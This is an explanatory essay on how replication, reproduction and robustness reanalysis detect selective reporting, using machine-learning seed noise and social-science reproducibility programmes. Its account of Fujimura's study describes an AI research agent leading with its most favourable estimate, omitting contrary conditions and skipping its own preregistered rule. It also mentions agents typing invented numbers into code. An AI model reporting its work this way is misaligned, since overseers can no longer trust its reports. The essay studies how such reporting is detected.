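# Re-running reported results: how independent replication checks selective reporting

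## Why a true result may need to be run again

Replication means testing a question again after someone has answered it, then comparing the two answers. Scientists use it to catch mistakes and, occasionally, fraud. It also guards against selective reporting, in which someone runs many trials and publishes only the best one. This can mislead readers even when the published number is accurate and no fraud is involved.

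The *sender* is the person, laboratory or AI system that produces results and reports them. The *receiver*, such as an editor, a regulator, a funder, or a company overseeing its own research agents, relies on the report and may check it. The sender knows how many things it tried, but the receiver usually sees only what the sender chose to show. *Selective reporting* means reporting true results chosen for being favourable, without saying what else the sender tried. It can happen without bad intent, as when a researcher tries several versions, reports only the one that worked and sincerely thinks of the rest as practice.

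The obvious remedy is to ask for the whole list. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, a set of principles from the American Statistical Association, ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, every decision about data collection and every analysis they ran. But the receiver has to take that list on trust, since a sender who leaves a failed run out of the paper can leave it off the list too. The other remedy is to do some of the work again. A *re-run* is any repetition of reported work by or for the receiver. (The prospect of one may also change what senders do beforehand.)

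### Scores that move on their own

A true result can come out differently the second time because most measurements depend partly on chance. In machine learning, this chance is easy to isolate. Training a model uses random numbers, for instance to set starting values and shuffle the training examples, and a computer generates all of them from one number, the *random seed*. The same seed always gives the same random choices, so changing only the seed shows how much the result varies by chance. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, measures this "seed noise" as the standard deviation of the final score across training runs that differ only in their seed. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a run's score from the average. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds of runs land within one standard deviation of the average and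 about 95% within two.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe learning late how much scores can vary between training runs. They were fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek, and for several weeks they attributed small differences in test scores to their training data and built five more datasets in response. Then they retrained one configuration, changing only the random seed. With three seeds, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point spread was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been interpreting.

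A model's score can change when the same experiment is run again with a different random seed. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents choose training data for small language models over five rounds. Most standard deviations across three training seeds were between one and three points, and the best agent's average gain was 2.3 points. Repeating only the test on a trained model usually changes the score less. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, tested each model three times and found that almost 90% of results varied by less than one point. Small tests can vary much more. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that scores on short mathematics benchmarks varied by 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds. One of those benchmarks has only 30 problems, so one more correct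 answer adds over three points.

### What a test can tell the receiver

Suppose an AI agent tests a change to how a model is trained, and the change has no effect. Scores vary between runs along a bell curve centered on an exactly known baseline, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between a run's score and the baseline then averages zero and mostly falls between −2 and +2 points.

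The *effect size* is how large a difference is, in points or some other unit. In this example, the true effect size is zero. The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the change had no effect (the *null hypothesis*) and the other assumptions hold. If only results in the favourable direction count as extreme, a single run at +1.54 has a p-value of about 0.06, and one at +1.645 has a p-value of 0.05, the customary threshold for statistical significance.

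A p-value describes how well the data fit one hypothetical explanation. Wasserstein and Lazar stress that it does not measure how big or important an effect is. In the example, a gain of 0.1 point averaged over 1,000 runs has a p-value under 0.001, while a gain of 1.5 points in a single run misses the threshold. A p-value also does not give the probability that the change works.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test reaches significance when an effect of a stated size is real. If the training change were worth 1 point, a single run would pass the 5% test only 26% of the time, and the average of nine runs would pass it 91% of the time. The number of runs needed rises quickly with noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose results had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, calculated that a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each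 recipe, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They did not have the resources for either. A receiver's re-run that finds no effect may also have been too small to detect one.

### The best of ten

Now let the agent make ten runs of its useless change, with ten different seeds, and report the highest score. With φ for the bell curve's density and Φ for the share of the curve below a given value, the average of the highest of ten runs is

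∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54.

So the agent reports, on average, a gain of 1.54 points from a change worth nothing. The report contains no false number, because the best run did get the reported score. The nine runs it leaves out average −0.17. The best run will almost always show some improvement, because the chance that all ten fall below zero is 1 in 1,024. More runs increase the reported gain slowly, from an average of +0.56 for the best of two to +2.51 for the best of a hundred and +3.24 for the best of a thousand.

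The same thing happens to significance tests. A test of a change with no effect passes the 5% threshold 5% of the time. Ten independent tests all fail with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which leaves a 40% chance of at least one "significant" success. The agent could report that success with a correctly computed p-value. But the 5% rate applies to a single test fixed in advance, and the reader of the report can't know about the other nine. Wasserstein and Lazar call p-values reported this way "essentially uninterpretable". They add that choosing what to present after looking at the results causes the same problem, even if the agent never ran ten formal tests.

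Selective reporting is also a problem in finance, where researchers backtest investment strategies by simulating how they would have performed on past prices. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) imagine a researcher who backtests ten strategies, none with any merit, on one year of data. They measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the variability of that return. The best of the ten should have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.57 in the backtest and zero afterwards. (The 1.57 comes from an approximation meant for large numbers of trials. The exact value is 1.54.) Longer records offer some protection, but with five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent configurations is almost guaranteed to find one with an impressive-looking ratio of 1, even if none has merit.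 The paper adds that analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried.

These calculations assume idealised noise, and real noise is less regular. The Greek scores above look more like an occasional collapse than a bell curve. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the inflation directly on 2,047 datasets, scoring prediction models by AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Picking the best of ten seeds raised the AUC by 0.045 on average, and raised it in 92% of the datasets. A separate experiment varied the number of seeds. For random forests, a method that relies on chance, the inflation rose from 0.012 with five seeds to 0.016 with ten and 0.026 with a hundred. For logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed, it was zero for any number of seeds. The inflation also nearly disappeared on large datasets, falling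 to about 0.005 at 10,000 rows. When runs barely differ, reporting only the best one is nearly harmless.

Nobody knows how often researchers try different seeds until the results look good. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) notes that none of the papers it builds on reports the effect of changing the seed. It says some researchers probably do this, but does not count how many.

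Choosing which true results to report needn't mislead anyone if the researcher explains the choice. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, one agent's work changed one model's science score by −1.8 points at the final round, by +1.4 at the round with the best overall feedback scores, and by +3.4 at the round that was best for science. Wang and colleagues report all three figures and say how they chose each round. A report of only the +3.4 would also have been true, but it would have left out the drop at the final round.

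### What happens on the next run

When the receiver retrains the model with a new seed, the agent's +1.54 tends to vanish. A result picked for being extreme tends to be less extreme when someone measures it again, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. The true effect here was zero, so the winning run's score came from unusually good luck, and the effect of luck on a new run averages zero.

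The *gap* is the reported result minus the replication's result. In the example it averages 1.54 points, and it would average the same if the change did work. If the change were truly worth 1 point, the best of ten runs would average +2.54 and the replication would average +1. So a gap is a sign that the report is inflated, but it doesn't by itself show that the effect is absent. If the sender makes one run and reports it regardless of the result, the gap averages zero.

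Checking whether one fresh run falls short of the reported result is a poor test for selective reporting. If the report gives the best of ten runs, a fresh run is an eleventh draw from the same distribution. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the highest, so the fresh run falls short ten times in eleven. But it also falls short of an honest single-run report half the time. A receiver who flagged every report whose fresh run came out lower would therefore have a *detection probability* (the chance of flagging a selectively reported result) of 91% and a *false-alarm probability* (the chance of flagging an honestly reported one) of 50%. Lowering the false-alarm probability while keeping the detection probability high takes more fresh runs and a rule that allows for noise.

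### Three kinds of re-run

Researchers have used "reproducibility" and "replicability" interchangeably. *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), from the Center for Open Science, acknowledges that the Center, a US nonprofit, has done so too. Its "Reproducibility Projects" collected new data, which makes them replications by the now standard usage. The paper defines the terms by what the checker keeps the same as in the original study.

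A *reproduction* applies the same analysis to the same data. For a computation, that means running the same code with the same inputs and seed. If the receiver reproduces the agent's winning run, the result will be +1.54 every time, whether the training change was useless or excellent, so the match is no evidence of whether the change helped.

Running the same experiment twice doesn't always produce exactly the same score. *LODESTAR* (2026), which presents a method for choosing among a language model's candidate answers, reports average scores of 0.5343 and 0.5333 from training one configuration twice with the same seed. Across three different seeds, the standard deviation was 0.0054, about five times that difference. The paper's statistical tests used the seed with the middle score rather than the best. Differences in hardware can have a much larger effect. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated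 the same model on five computing clusters and found that its score on a 30-problem test varied by up to 8%. A reader who treats every mismatch as evidence of fabrication will therefore accuse some honest researchers.

A *robustness reanalysis* applies a different reasonable analysis to the same data. In the example, the receiver might rescore the winning model's answers under another rule, such as one more lenient about format. The total may change a little, but the answers still come from the lucky run, so most of the +1.54 will probably remain. This check is effective when the sender has selected among analyses instead of runs, as when the agent trains once, scores the answers in ten ways and reports the most flattering score. Ten scorings of the same answers tend to be similar, so reporting the best one would usually add less than 1.54, but the receiver would see whatever it did add by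 trying the other nine.

A *replication* tests the same question on new data, or trains with new random seeds. In the example, its results average zero. It is the only one of the three in which chance varies afresh, so it is the only one that can show regression to the mean.

A replication that reuses the original code can repeat its errors. If a bug adds 1.5 points to every run that includes the training change, a reproduction will confirm the gain, and so will a replication with a thousand new seeds if it uses the same code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, by Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, distinguishes re-running the original code from rebuilding the analysis from the paper's description. Rebuilding exposes a program that does something other than what the paper describes. In their system, AI agents write the new code without seeing the original, and a further step traces each disagreement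 to its source, which may be an error in the new code or a vague description in the paper.

They also had to screen for numbers that an agent had typed straight into its program instead of computing them. Re-running the code doesn't reveal this, because the program prints the same invented number again. It doesn't reveal fabricated data either, because a correct analysis of the same fabricated measurements gives the same answer each time.

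| Fault | Reproduction | Robustness reanalysis | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented numbers | Exposes a made-up result; misses made-up data, or a result typed into the code | Exposes a made-up result; misses made-up data | Shows a gap, but not its cause |
| Coding error | Only if the receiver writes new code | Only if the new analysis replaces the faulty code | Only if the receiver writes new code |
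| Favourable choice of analysis | No | Yes | Exposes a gain that came from chance; misses a bias built into the analysis |
| Favourable choice of run | No | Rarely | Yes |

Replication detects the most faults, but a gap between the original result and the new one could come from selective reporting, a forged dataset, or bad luck in the re-run. Reproduction detects far fewer, but those it finds are often hard to explain away. If the sender's own code and data give a number further from the reported one than hardware differences could account for, someone has to explain where the reported number came from. Passing one check is also a poor guide to passing another. The Center for Open Science drew that conclusion from a large programme that applied all three checks to published claims in the social and behavioural sciences and found that successful reproduction did not by itself imply successful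 replication.

### Every number reproduced

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, ran a system in which one AI agent chose a research question, carried out the study and wrote the paper, with no research advice from people. A second AI system, from a different developer, reviewed the first draft using a copy of the draft and its records. Its instructions were to re-run the study before judging it. Fujimura reported all five runs, and in each one the reviewer reproduced the draft's numbers and gave the draft 5 out of 5 for verifiability. In one run, the regenerated paper matched the submitted one byte for byte.

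The reviewer still asked for major revisions to four of the five drafts, and its main objections were about interpretation. One draft was about how the placement of training points affects a computer's ability to find small wetlands on a map. The agent had four estimates, from four ways of splitting the data, and the abstract opened with the largest. The abstract also left out planned conditions that had given different results. For scale, when four independent estimates differ only by noise, the largest is on average about one standard deviation above the true value. The revised paper reported a gain on the split the agent had originally planned, and said that the gain did not carry over reliably from one mapping project to another.

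Another draft tested whether numerical summaries of satellite images help to match wetlands that flood and dry in similar ways. The agent had planned control runs that should show no effect, some with the summaries shuffled and some with other random seeds, but these produced changes as large as the real summaries did. Before seeing any results, the agent had written a rule for how to qualify its claim in light of the controls, but it reported the improvement in the abstract without applying that rule. This was the only finding in the series that the reviewer rated critical. The final version states that an increment attributable to the embeddings (the satellite summaries) "was not established".

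The reviewer found this by comparing the draft with the plans, not by re-computing the result. The comparison was possible because the system kept append-only records, with plans filed before the experiments that used them. Someone with only the abstract and the code behind its headline number would have reproduced that number and had no reason to ask for more. A replication on other wetlands might have shown that the first gain was fragile, but not that the agent already had evidence of this.

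Five runs with one research model are weak evidence of how often AI agents report in this way. Fujimura also notes that the reviewer re-ran the agent's own code rather than an independent implementation, so a bug shared by every run would have gone undetected. The study's registered plan was amended after results were seen, three runs into the planned series, to count an earlier pilot run and stop one run sooner. The paper reports this deviation, so a reader who distrusts the pilot can set it aside and look at the other four runs.

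## Re-running an analysis on the same data

Fujimura's reviewer started with the study's data, code and plans. A receiver who wants to check a published paper usually has to obtain them first, and many checks fail because the receiver can't get the data. A receiver who does get it then decides how far back in the analysis to start, runs the code, compares the output with the paper, and tries other reasonable analyses of the same data.

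### Getting the data and code

SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a large programme funded by a US defence research agency, applied all three kinds of re-run to social and behavioural science. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) led the reproduction part, reported in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*. They drew a stratified random sample of 600 papers published in 62 journals from 2009 to 2018. Data were available for 144 papers (24%), and the team obtained source data to rebuild the datasets for another 38. Of these 182 papers, the team tested 143 and reproduced 105 at least approximately, which is 73.5% of the papers tested but only 17.5% of those sampled.

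Data sharing varies widely by field. Saunders notes in *Half the Building Is Still Standing* that data were available for 54% of the political science papers and 2.9% of the education papers.

Data also disappear with time. In *Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018*, Minocher, Atmaca and colleagues (2021) looked for the data behind 560 papers, online and by writing to the authors. They recovered data for 30%, and the chance of recovery halved with every six years since publication. They estimated that when they had usable data and could follow the analysis, the published results had a 96% chance of agreeing with their own. That estimate may be too high for the field as a whole, because researchers who keep their data in order may also make fewer mistakes.

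When most authors share nothing, a missing dataset is weak evidence against any one of them. It is stronger evidence where a journal requires sharing, and such rules seem to work. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, used an AI workflow to re-run the analyses of 384 political science papers. They fully reproduced 29.6% of the papers from before the data-sharing rules and 79.8% of those from after. When they could get a paper's data and code, they succeeded 94.4% of the time.

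Anyone who can reject a piece of work can go further and re-run the analysis before accepting it. The American Economic Association appointed a data editor in 2018 to do this for its journals. Vilhuber (2022), the first data editor, describes more than 1,000 such checks in about two years.

### The final dataset or the raw data

Raw data are the records as the researchers collected them. Before the main analysis, the researchers clean these records by dropping some participants, combining answers into scores and deciding how to handle missing values. A replication package often contains only the resulting final dataset and the code for the last steps of the analysis.

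Starting from the final dataset is easier than starting from the raw data, but it hides every choice made in preparing that dataset. For example, a researcher might try five rules for excluding inattentive participants and save the dataset that gives the strongest effect. Anyone who re-runs the analysis on that file will reproduce the effect exactly, but starting from the raw data would let them see the exclusion rule and try another.

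The Institute for Replication, which organises teams to re-run published social science, measured the difference in a project with the journal *Psychological Science*. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes the results. Sixty-seven teams followed a common protocol to examine 64 articles from 2024 and 2025, about 44% of those eligible.

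| Starting point | Complete data available | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final dataset | 74.6% | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| Raw data | 46.3% | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

Much of the drop from 58.2% to 28.4% probably comes from missing files. Assuming a full reproduction needs complete data, the teams fully reproduced about 78% of the articles that had a complete final dataset and about 61% of those that had complete raw data. The remaining difference is still informative because it comes from the stage where researchers turn raw data into a final dataset, making choices that readers seldom see.

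Replication packages in economics and political science also often lack raw data. Brodeur and co-authors (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science*, found cleaned data and code in nearly all the packages they examined, but raw data in only about 30%. They had picked journals that enforce their data policies, so the shares are probably lower at other journals. A receiver who can set the terms should therefore ask specifically for the raw data and the cleaning code.

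### Running the code and comparing the numbers

Code that ran on its author's computer often fails on someone else's because a file is missing, a folder has another name, or a newer version of the software behaves differently. Good instructions seem to help. Using the final data, teams in the *Psychological Science* project fully reproduced 87.5% of the packages that had a clear README (a file explaining what is in the package and how to run it). The rate was 48.3% with an unclear README and 50.0% with none. However, only 16 packages had a clear README, and authors who write good instructions may also write better code.

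Some teams also found packages that seemed to have changed since publication. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio point out that such changes make it hard to tell whether a discrepancy was there from the start. They recommend repositories that keep permanent versions and want journals to ask for the package while a paper is still under revision.

Once the code runs, whoever re-runs the analysis needs a rule for what counts as a match, preferably written down before they see the output. Miske and colleagues used two rules. They rated 53.6% of the tested papers as precisely reproduced (95% confidence interval 45.8% to 60.7%). The share rose to 73.5% when they also counted papers whose effects came within 15% of the original.

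A tolerance of 15% is generous when a result is near a significance threshold. Suppose an estimate is exactly two standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Its p-value, counting extremes in both directions, is 0.046. If the re-run gives an estimate 14% smaller with the same standard error, the p-value rises to 0.085. The re-run matches the original within the tolerance, but the result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

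How well the numbers match depends heavily on what the authors shared. The programme's summary, the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), reports that teams with the original data and code reproduced 91% of papers approximately and 77% precisely. When teams had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, the rates fell to 38% and 11%. A team rebuilding a dataset has to guess at any step the paper leaves out, and from the outside a wrong guess looks the same as an error in the original, so the lower rates don't show that the authors in the second group made far more mistakes.

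Reading the code reveals problems that running it does not. The *Psychological Science* teams found at least one coding error or reporting inconsistency in about 63% of articles. Most of these articles had only minor problems, but 40.5% of the flagged articles, or about a quarter of all articles, had at least one problem that could affect an estimate, its significance or its interpretation.

The receiver can also compare the paper with the authors' plan, which is how Fujimura's reviewer found an unreported rule. About three quarters of the *Psychological Science* articles had a preregistered study, meaning one whose authors had filed a plan in advance. Of these 50 articles, 42 departed from the plan somewhere, and 17 of the 42 disclosed none of their departures. A departure can be harmless or even an improvement, but if it is undisclosed, readers cannot judge whether the authors made it because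 of what they saw in the data.

Even a complete match leaves the main question open. As Vilhuber puts it, a replication package may be "reproducible, but wrong".

### Trying other reasonable analyses

Two competent analysts with the same data and the same question will often make different choices about whom to exclude, what to control for and which statistical model to use. The robustness part of SCORE measured how much these choices affect results. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026) examined one claim from each of 100 studies from 2009 to 2018. At least five analysts per claim independently reanalysed the original data, making their own decisions, and other experts assessed whether the analyses were statistically appropriate.

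They compared effect sizes using Cohen's *d*, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original result, and 57% came within 0.20. By the usual convention an effect of 0.2 is small, so a reanalysis could find no effect where the original found a small one and still fall within the wider tolerance. Conclusions varied less than effect sizes did. 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite.

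The spread of results across reanalyses shows how much room there was for selective reporting, not whether it occurred. If researchers tried a dozen analyses and published the strongest result, most reanalyses should produce weaker ones, whereas if they chose one analysis in advance, the reanalyses should fall on both sides of the published result.

On that test, the economics and political science papers do fairly well. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* reports that 72% of the significant estimates remained significant and in the same direction when reanalyzed, and that the median effect was 99% of the published one. If most authors had picked their most flattering analysis, the median should have been lower. However, a median can hide a minority of badly inflated results, and the papers came from journals with strict data rules. The reanalyses also used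 the original data, so they kept any chance effects in the sample. SCORE's replications with new data found effects less than half the original size.

The same project found that more experienced teams reported less robustness, perhaps because they knew better which alternative analyses might change the result. Whatever the reason, the result of a robustness reanalysis depends partly on who chooses the alternatives.

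### Who picks the checks

Many papers already contain robustness checks, in which the authors change the sample or the control variables and show that the result holds. But the authors chose which checks to report. In *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, Sekeres works out what such checks are worth to a journal editor.

In the model, the editor begins with a probability π that a hypothesis is true. The researcher runs *n* analyses from a fixed list of reasonable ones and submits whichever ones they like. Each analysis comes out favourable with probability β if the hypothesis is true and with a smaller probability α if it is false, independently of the others. The editor's payoff is 1 for publishing a true claim, −ℓ for publishing a false one, and 0 for rejecting a claim. So the editor should publish if the probability that the claim is true is at least ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

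Suppose π is 0.25, α is 0.1, β is 0.6 and ℓ is 4, so the threshold for publication is an 80% probability that the hypothesis is true. The editor asks for three favourable analyses. If the researcher ran only three analyses and all were favourable, each one multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by β/α, which is 6. The odds therefore go from 3 to 1 against to 72 to 1 in favour, which is a probability of 98.6%.

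A researcher who runs more than three can drop the failures. What the editor learns is then only that at least three analyses out of *n* were favourable. Let A₁ be the probability of that for a true hypothesis and A₀ the probability for a false one. The probability that the hypothesis is true is

πA₁ / (πA₁ + (1 − π)A₀).

| Analyses run (*n*) | A false hypothesis qualifies | A true hypothesis qualifies | Probability of truth, given three favourable |
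|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 21.6% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 98.8% | 82% |
| 20 | 32.3% | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 50 | 88.8% | over 99.9% | 27% |
| 100 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 25% |

The editor sees the same three favourable analyses in every row. Once the researcher has run 100 analyses, those three provide no evidence, and the editor's estimate returns to its initial 25%. Sekeres proves that the same happens with any fixed number of sender-chosen checks as the number of analyses grows. The editor could demand more checks from researchers who run more analyses, but would need to know *n*, which a selective reporter leaves out.

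Now suppose the editor draws *r* analyses at random from the list, after the researcher has submitted. If *y* of them are favourable, the odds that the hypothesis is true become

π/(1 − π) × (β/α)ʸ × ((1 − β)/(1 − α))ʳ⁻ʸ,

and the editor publishes if they are at least ℓ. This is a *likelihood-ratio rule*. Each result multiplies the odds by how much more probable that result is under a true hypothesis than under a false one. With the numbers above, a favourable result multiplies them by 6 and an unfavourable one by 4/9.

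With five random checks, three favourable results raise the probability that the hypothesis is true to 93%, while two raise it to only 51%. The editor therefore publishes if at least three are favourable. Under this rule, 0.9% of false hypotheses and 68% of true ones are published. With ten checks, the threshold rises to five favourable results, and the rates become 0.2% and 83%. If the list of analyses is long, these rates don't depend on how many the researcher tried. Three favourable results among five analyses drawn by the editor are much better evidence than three favourable results reported by a researcher who ran twenty analyses and left out the failures.

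The researcher must not control which analyses are drawn for checking. Sekeres assumes *commitment*, meaning that the editor fixes the checking rule in advance and cannot change it later, and the researcher learns which analyses the editor has drawn only after submitting. If the two can renegotiate the draw once results are known, the checks themselves become selective.

The list of reasonable analyses must also be fixed before anyone sees the results. A researcher who writes the list afterwards can fill it with analyses that pass, and a random draw from it will then pass too. The list must include the choices a sceptic would question, but every analysis on it must address the same claim. Preregistered plans could supply such a list, but most are not detailed enough. In the *Psychological Science* sample, fewer than half the plans covered data cleaning and only a minority listed robustness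 checks.

A fixed list of analyses doesn't stop a researcher from testing many hypotheses and submitting only the one that looks best. Suppose each hypothesis has a list of five analyses, and the editor runs all five and requires three to be favourable. A single false hypothesis passes 0.9% of the time, but a researcher who submits the best-looking of a hundred false hypotheses succeeds 58% of the time.

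The assumption of independence is also a serious weakness, as Sekeres acknowledges. Analyses of the same data tend to succeed or fail together because a lucky sample helps all of them. In the extreme case where five checks always agree, five favourable results provide no more evidence than one. The probability of truth in the example is then 67%, below the threshold for publication. Correlation makes random checks less informative but not useless, and an editor who ignores it will be overconfident.

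New data can help show whether a result depended on luck in the original sample. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, uses AI agents to search for better ways of combining economic forecasts. It logs what the agents try, then evaluates their methods on data held out until the search is over. The held-out data help separate real improvements from methods that merely suited the first sample.

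### AI systems as checkers

Checking by hand is expensive. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one study across ten top economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data editor.

They also ran a randomised trial to test whether AI could help. At seven events in 2024, they assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published article, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks. Human-only teams worked without AI, and AI-assisted teams used ChatGPT however they liked. In the AI-led teams, people had to pass everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, code or data themselves.

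| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The organisers had already reproduced the selected results with small adjustments, so the 94% reflects the teams' performance, not how reproducible the literature is. The 37% is long out of date because it comes from 2024 models used through a chat window. The finding about errors may stay relevant for longer. Across all the teams, a team missed 85% of the known errors on average, so finding no errors in a day's work is weak evidence that there are none, whoever does the checking.

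Kohler and colleagues gave newer models the harder task of rebuilding each analysis without the original code. On 48 papers, seven combinations of model and software produced estimates with the same sign as the originals 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the combination. Always guessing "positive" would have scored 68%. For the best combination, over 80% of the estimates fell within the original 95% confidence interval. Among the five combinations with a known price, rebuilding a paper's analysis cost between $0.93 and $7.54. Average run times ranged from 8 to 35 minutes. The most accurate combination was the slowest and most expensive, but it still cost a small fraction of what human checking does.

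The Institute for Replication had already classed all 48 papers as fully reproducible from their own code, so a mismatch seldom means that the published number is wrong. This makes the study a useful measure of false alarms. Even the best combination got the sign wrong for about 9% of its estimates. Mismatches arose most often because a paper's description left out or contradicted something in its code. For example, one paper did not say how its data identified Democrats. One agent assumed party code 100 and got a poor match, while another assumed the correct code, 200.

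The agents' results also varied between runs. When Kohler and colleagues ran two of the systems three times on 20 papers, the overall grades for most tables hardly changed, but about half the individual estimates differed significantly from one run to the next. A receiver should therefore repeat such a check before attributing a mismatch to the paper.

Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied AI checking on a much larger scale. They downloaded the 4,452 available packages for articles published in five leading economics journals since 2000. Their workflow reruns the original calculations, compares the results with the published ones, and flags discrepancies. It flagged at least one discrepancy in 78% of the articles or their appendices (3,460).

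That figure counts flags, and it may be less serious than it sounds because an economics article contains so many numbers. The papers that Kohler and colleagues used averaged 296 filled table cells, not counting online appendices. If each cell had an independent 0.5% chance of a mismatch, 77% of papers with that many cells would have at least one.

The workflow also tested how much results depend on single observations. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing one unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Such a change is alarming if the estimate is the paper's main finding. It may be trivial if the estimate is in a secondary table and close to zero, because even a tiny change is then a large percentage.

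A flagged discrepancy shows that one run of one package gave a different number from the one in print. The cause could be a typing error, a revised file, a software change, a mistake by the checker, or a real error that changes the conclusion. The direction of confirmed discrepancies is more informative about selective reporting than their number. Careless mistakes should help the author's claim about as often as they hurt it, so at least 35 of 50 independent discrepancies would help by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Even that result would not prove intent, since people tend to recheck disappointing numbers more carefully than pleasing ones.

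Someone has to verify the issues that AI models flag in papers, and few of them turn out to be grave. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, cites an exercise by *The Economist* and Refine, a research-verification firm. Refine ran several AI models over 100 papers that five top economics journals had accepted in 2026, and a human reviewer briefly checked the serious errors. The models flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

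An AI model's error flags can be badly wrong without expert review. In November 2026 an audit that used an AI model to examine astrophysics papers reported 872 "major errors". For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) passed a few of them to Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist. The first was a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous, but supported by evidence and not an error. Torrey had co-written one of the papers that criticised the claim, so had no obvious reason to be lenient. A few flags are too small a sample to estimate an error rate for all 872, but it is a bad sign that the first on the list was not an error in Torrey's view.

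AI checkers have become much better at finding real errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured *recall*, the share of true errors that a checker detects, in economics papers with known errors. The best models' recall rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months, and the lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold over the past year. The 99% applies to papers with a single error, and recall is lower when a paper has several. The models' stated confidence is too unreliable to decide which flags a person can skip. High recall also doesn't mean few false alarms, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured separately, using an older model than the one that reached 99%.

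A replication report needs to be as open to checking as the paper it criticises. Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, describes an anonymous audit of work by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. Two AI agents tried to replicate their analyses and a third checked the results. The audit reported several problems, but whoever ran it published only a summary, without data or code, so nobody could re-run it to see whether the mistakes were the economists' or the agents'.

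## Repeating a study with new data and judging the outcome

A replication can show whether a result depended on luck in the original sample. But the new result will almost never equal the old one exactly, so readers need a rule for deciding how large a difference matters and enough data to apply it reliably.

Whoever repeats a study should decide before starting what will count as success or failure, because someone who picks the rule afterwards can report selectively too. *Execution of Replications*, a handbook chapter from FORRT, a network that teaches open research methods, describes stating this rule in advance as the most important part of a preregistration. The rule can have stages. For example, if a study is meant to put people in a bad mood, the plan can require evidence that their mood changed before the main result counts as a success or a failure.

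### How large to make it

The obvious plan is to make the replication large enough to detect the effect the original study reported. *Why Are Replication Rates So Low?* (Vu, 2023) calls this the common power rule. For 90% power at the two-sided 5% threshold, the replication needs enough data to reduce the standard error of its estimate to the reported effect divided by 3.24.

The rule gives a replication a 90% chance of success only if the reported effect is exactly right. The chance drops to 37% if the true effect is half the reported one and rises to nearly 100% if it is double. Overestimates therefore reduce power much more than underestimates increase it, so average power is below 90% even if the original estimates are right on average. Vu calculates that, even without selective reporting, replications of studies that had 33% power would succeed only about half the time. Calculations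 based on this problem alone predict the success rates of two large replication projects to within three percentage points, but they explain only part of the shortfall in a third.

Selective reporting leads to smaller replications when the receiver uses the reported gain to decide how many fresh runs to do, because a more exaggerated gain seems to need fewer runs to detect. Suppose an AI agent's training change has a true effect of half a point, and the agent reports the best of ten runs. The reported gain averages 2.04 points, and a receiver who believes that figure would calculate that three fresh runs give 90% power. Three runs would actually reach significance only 14% of the time.

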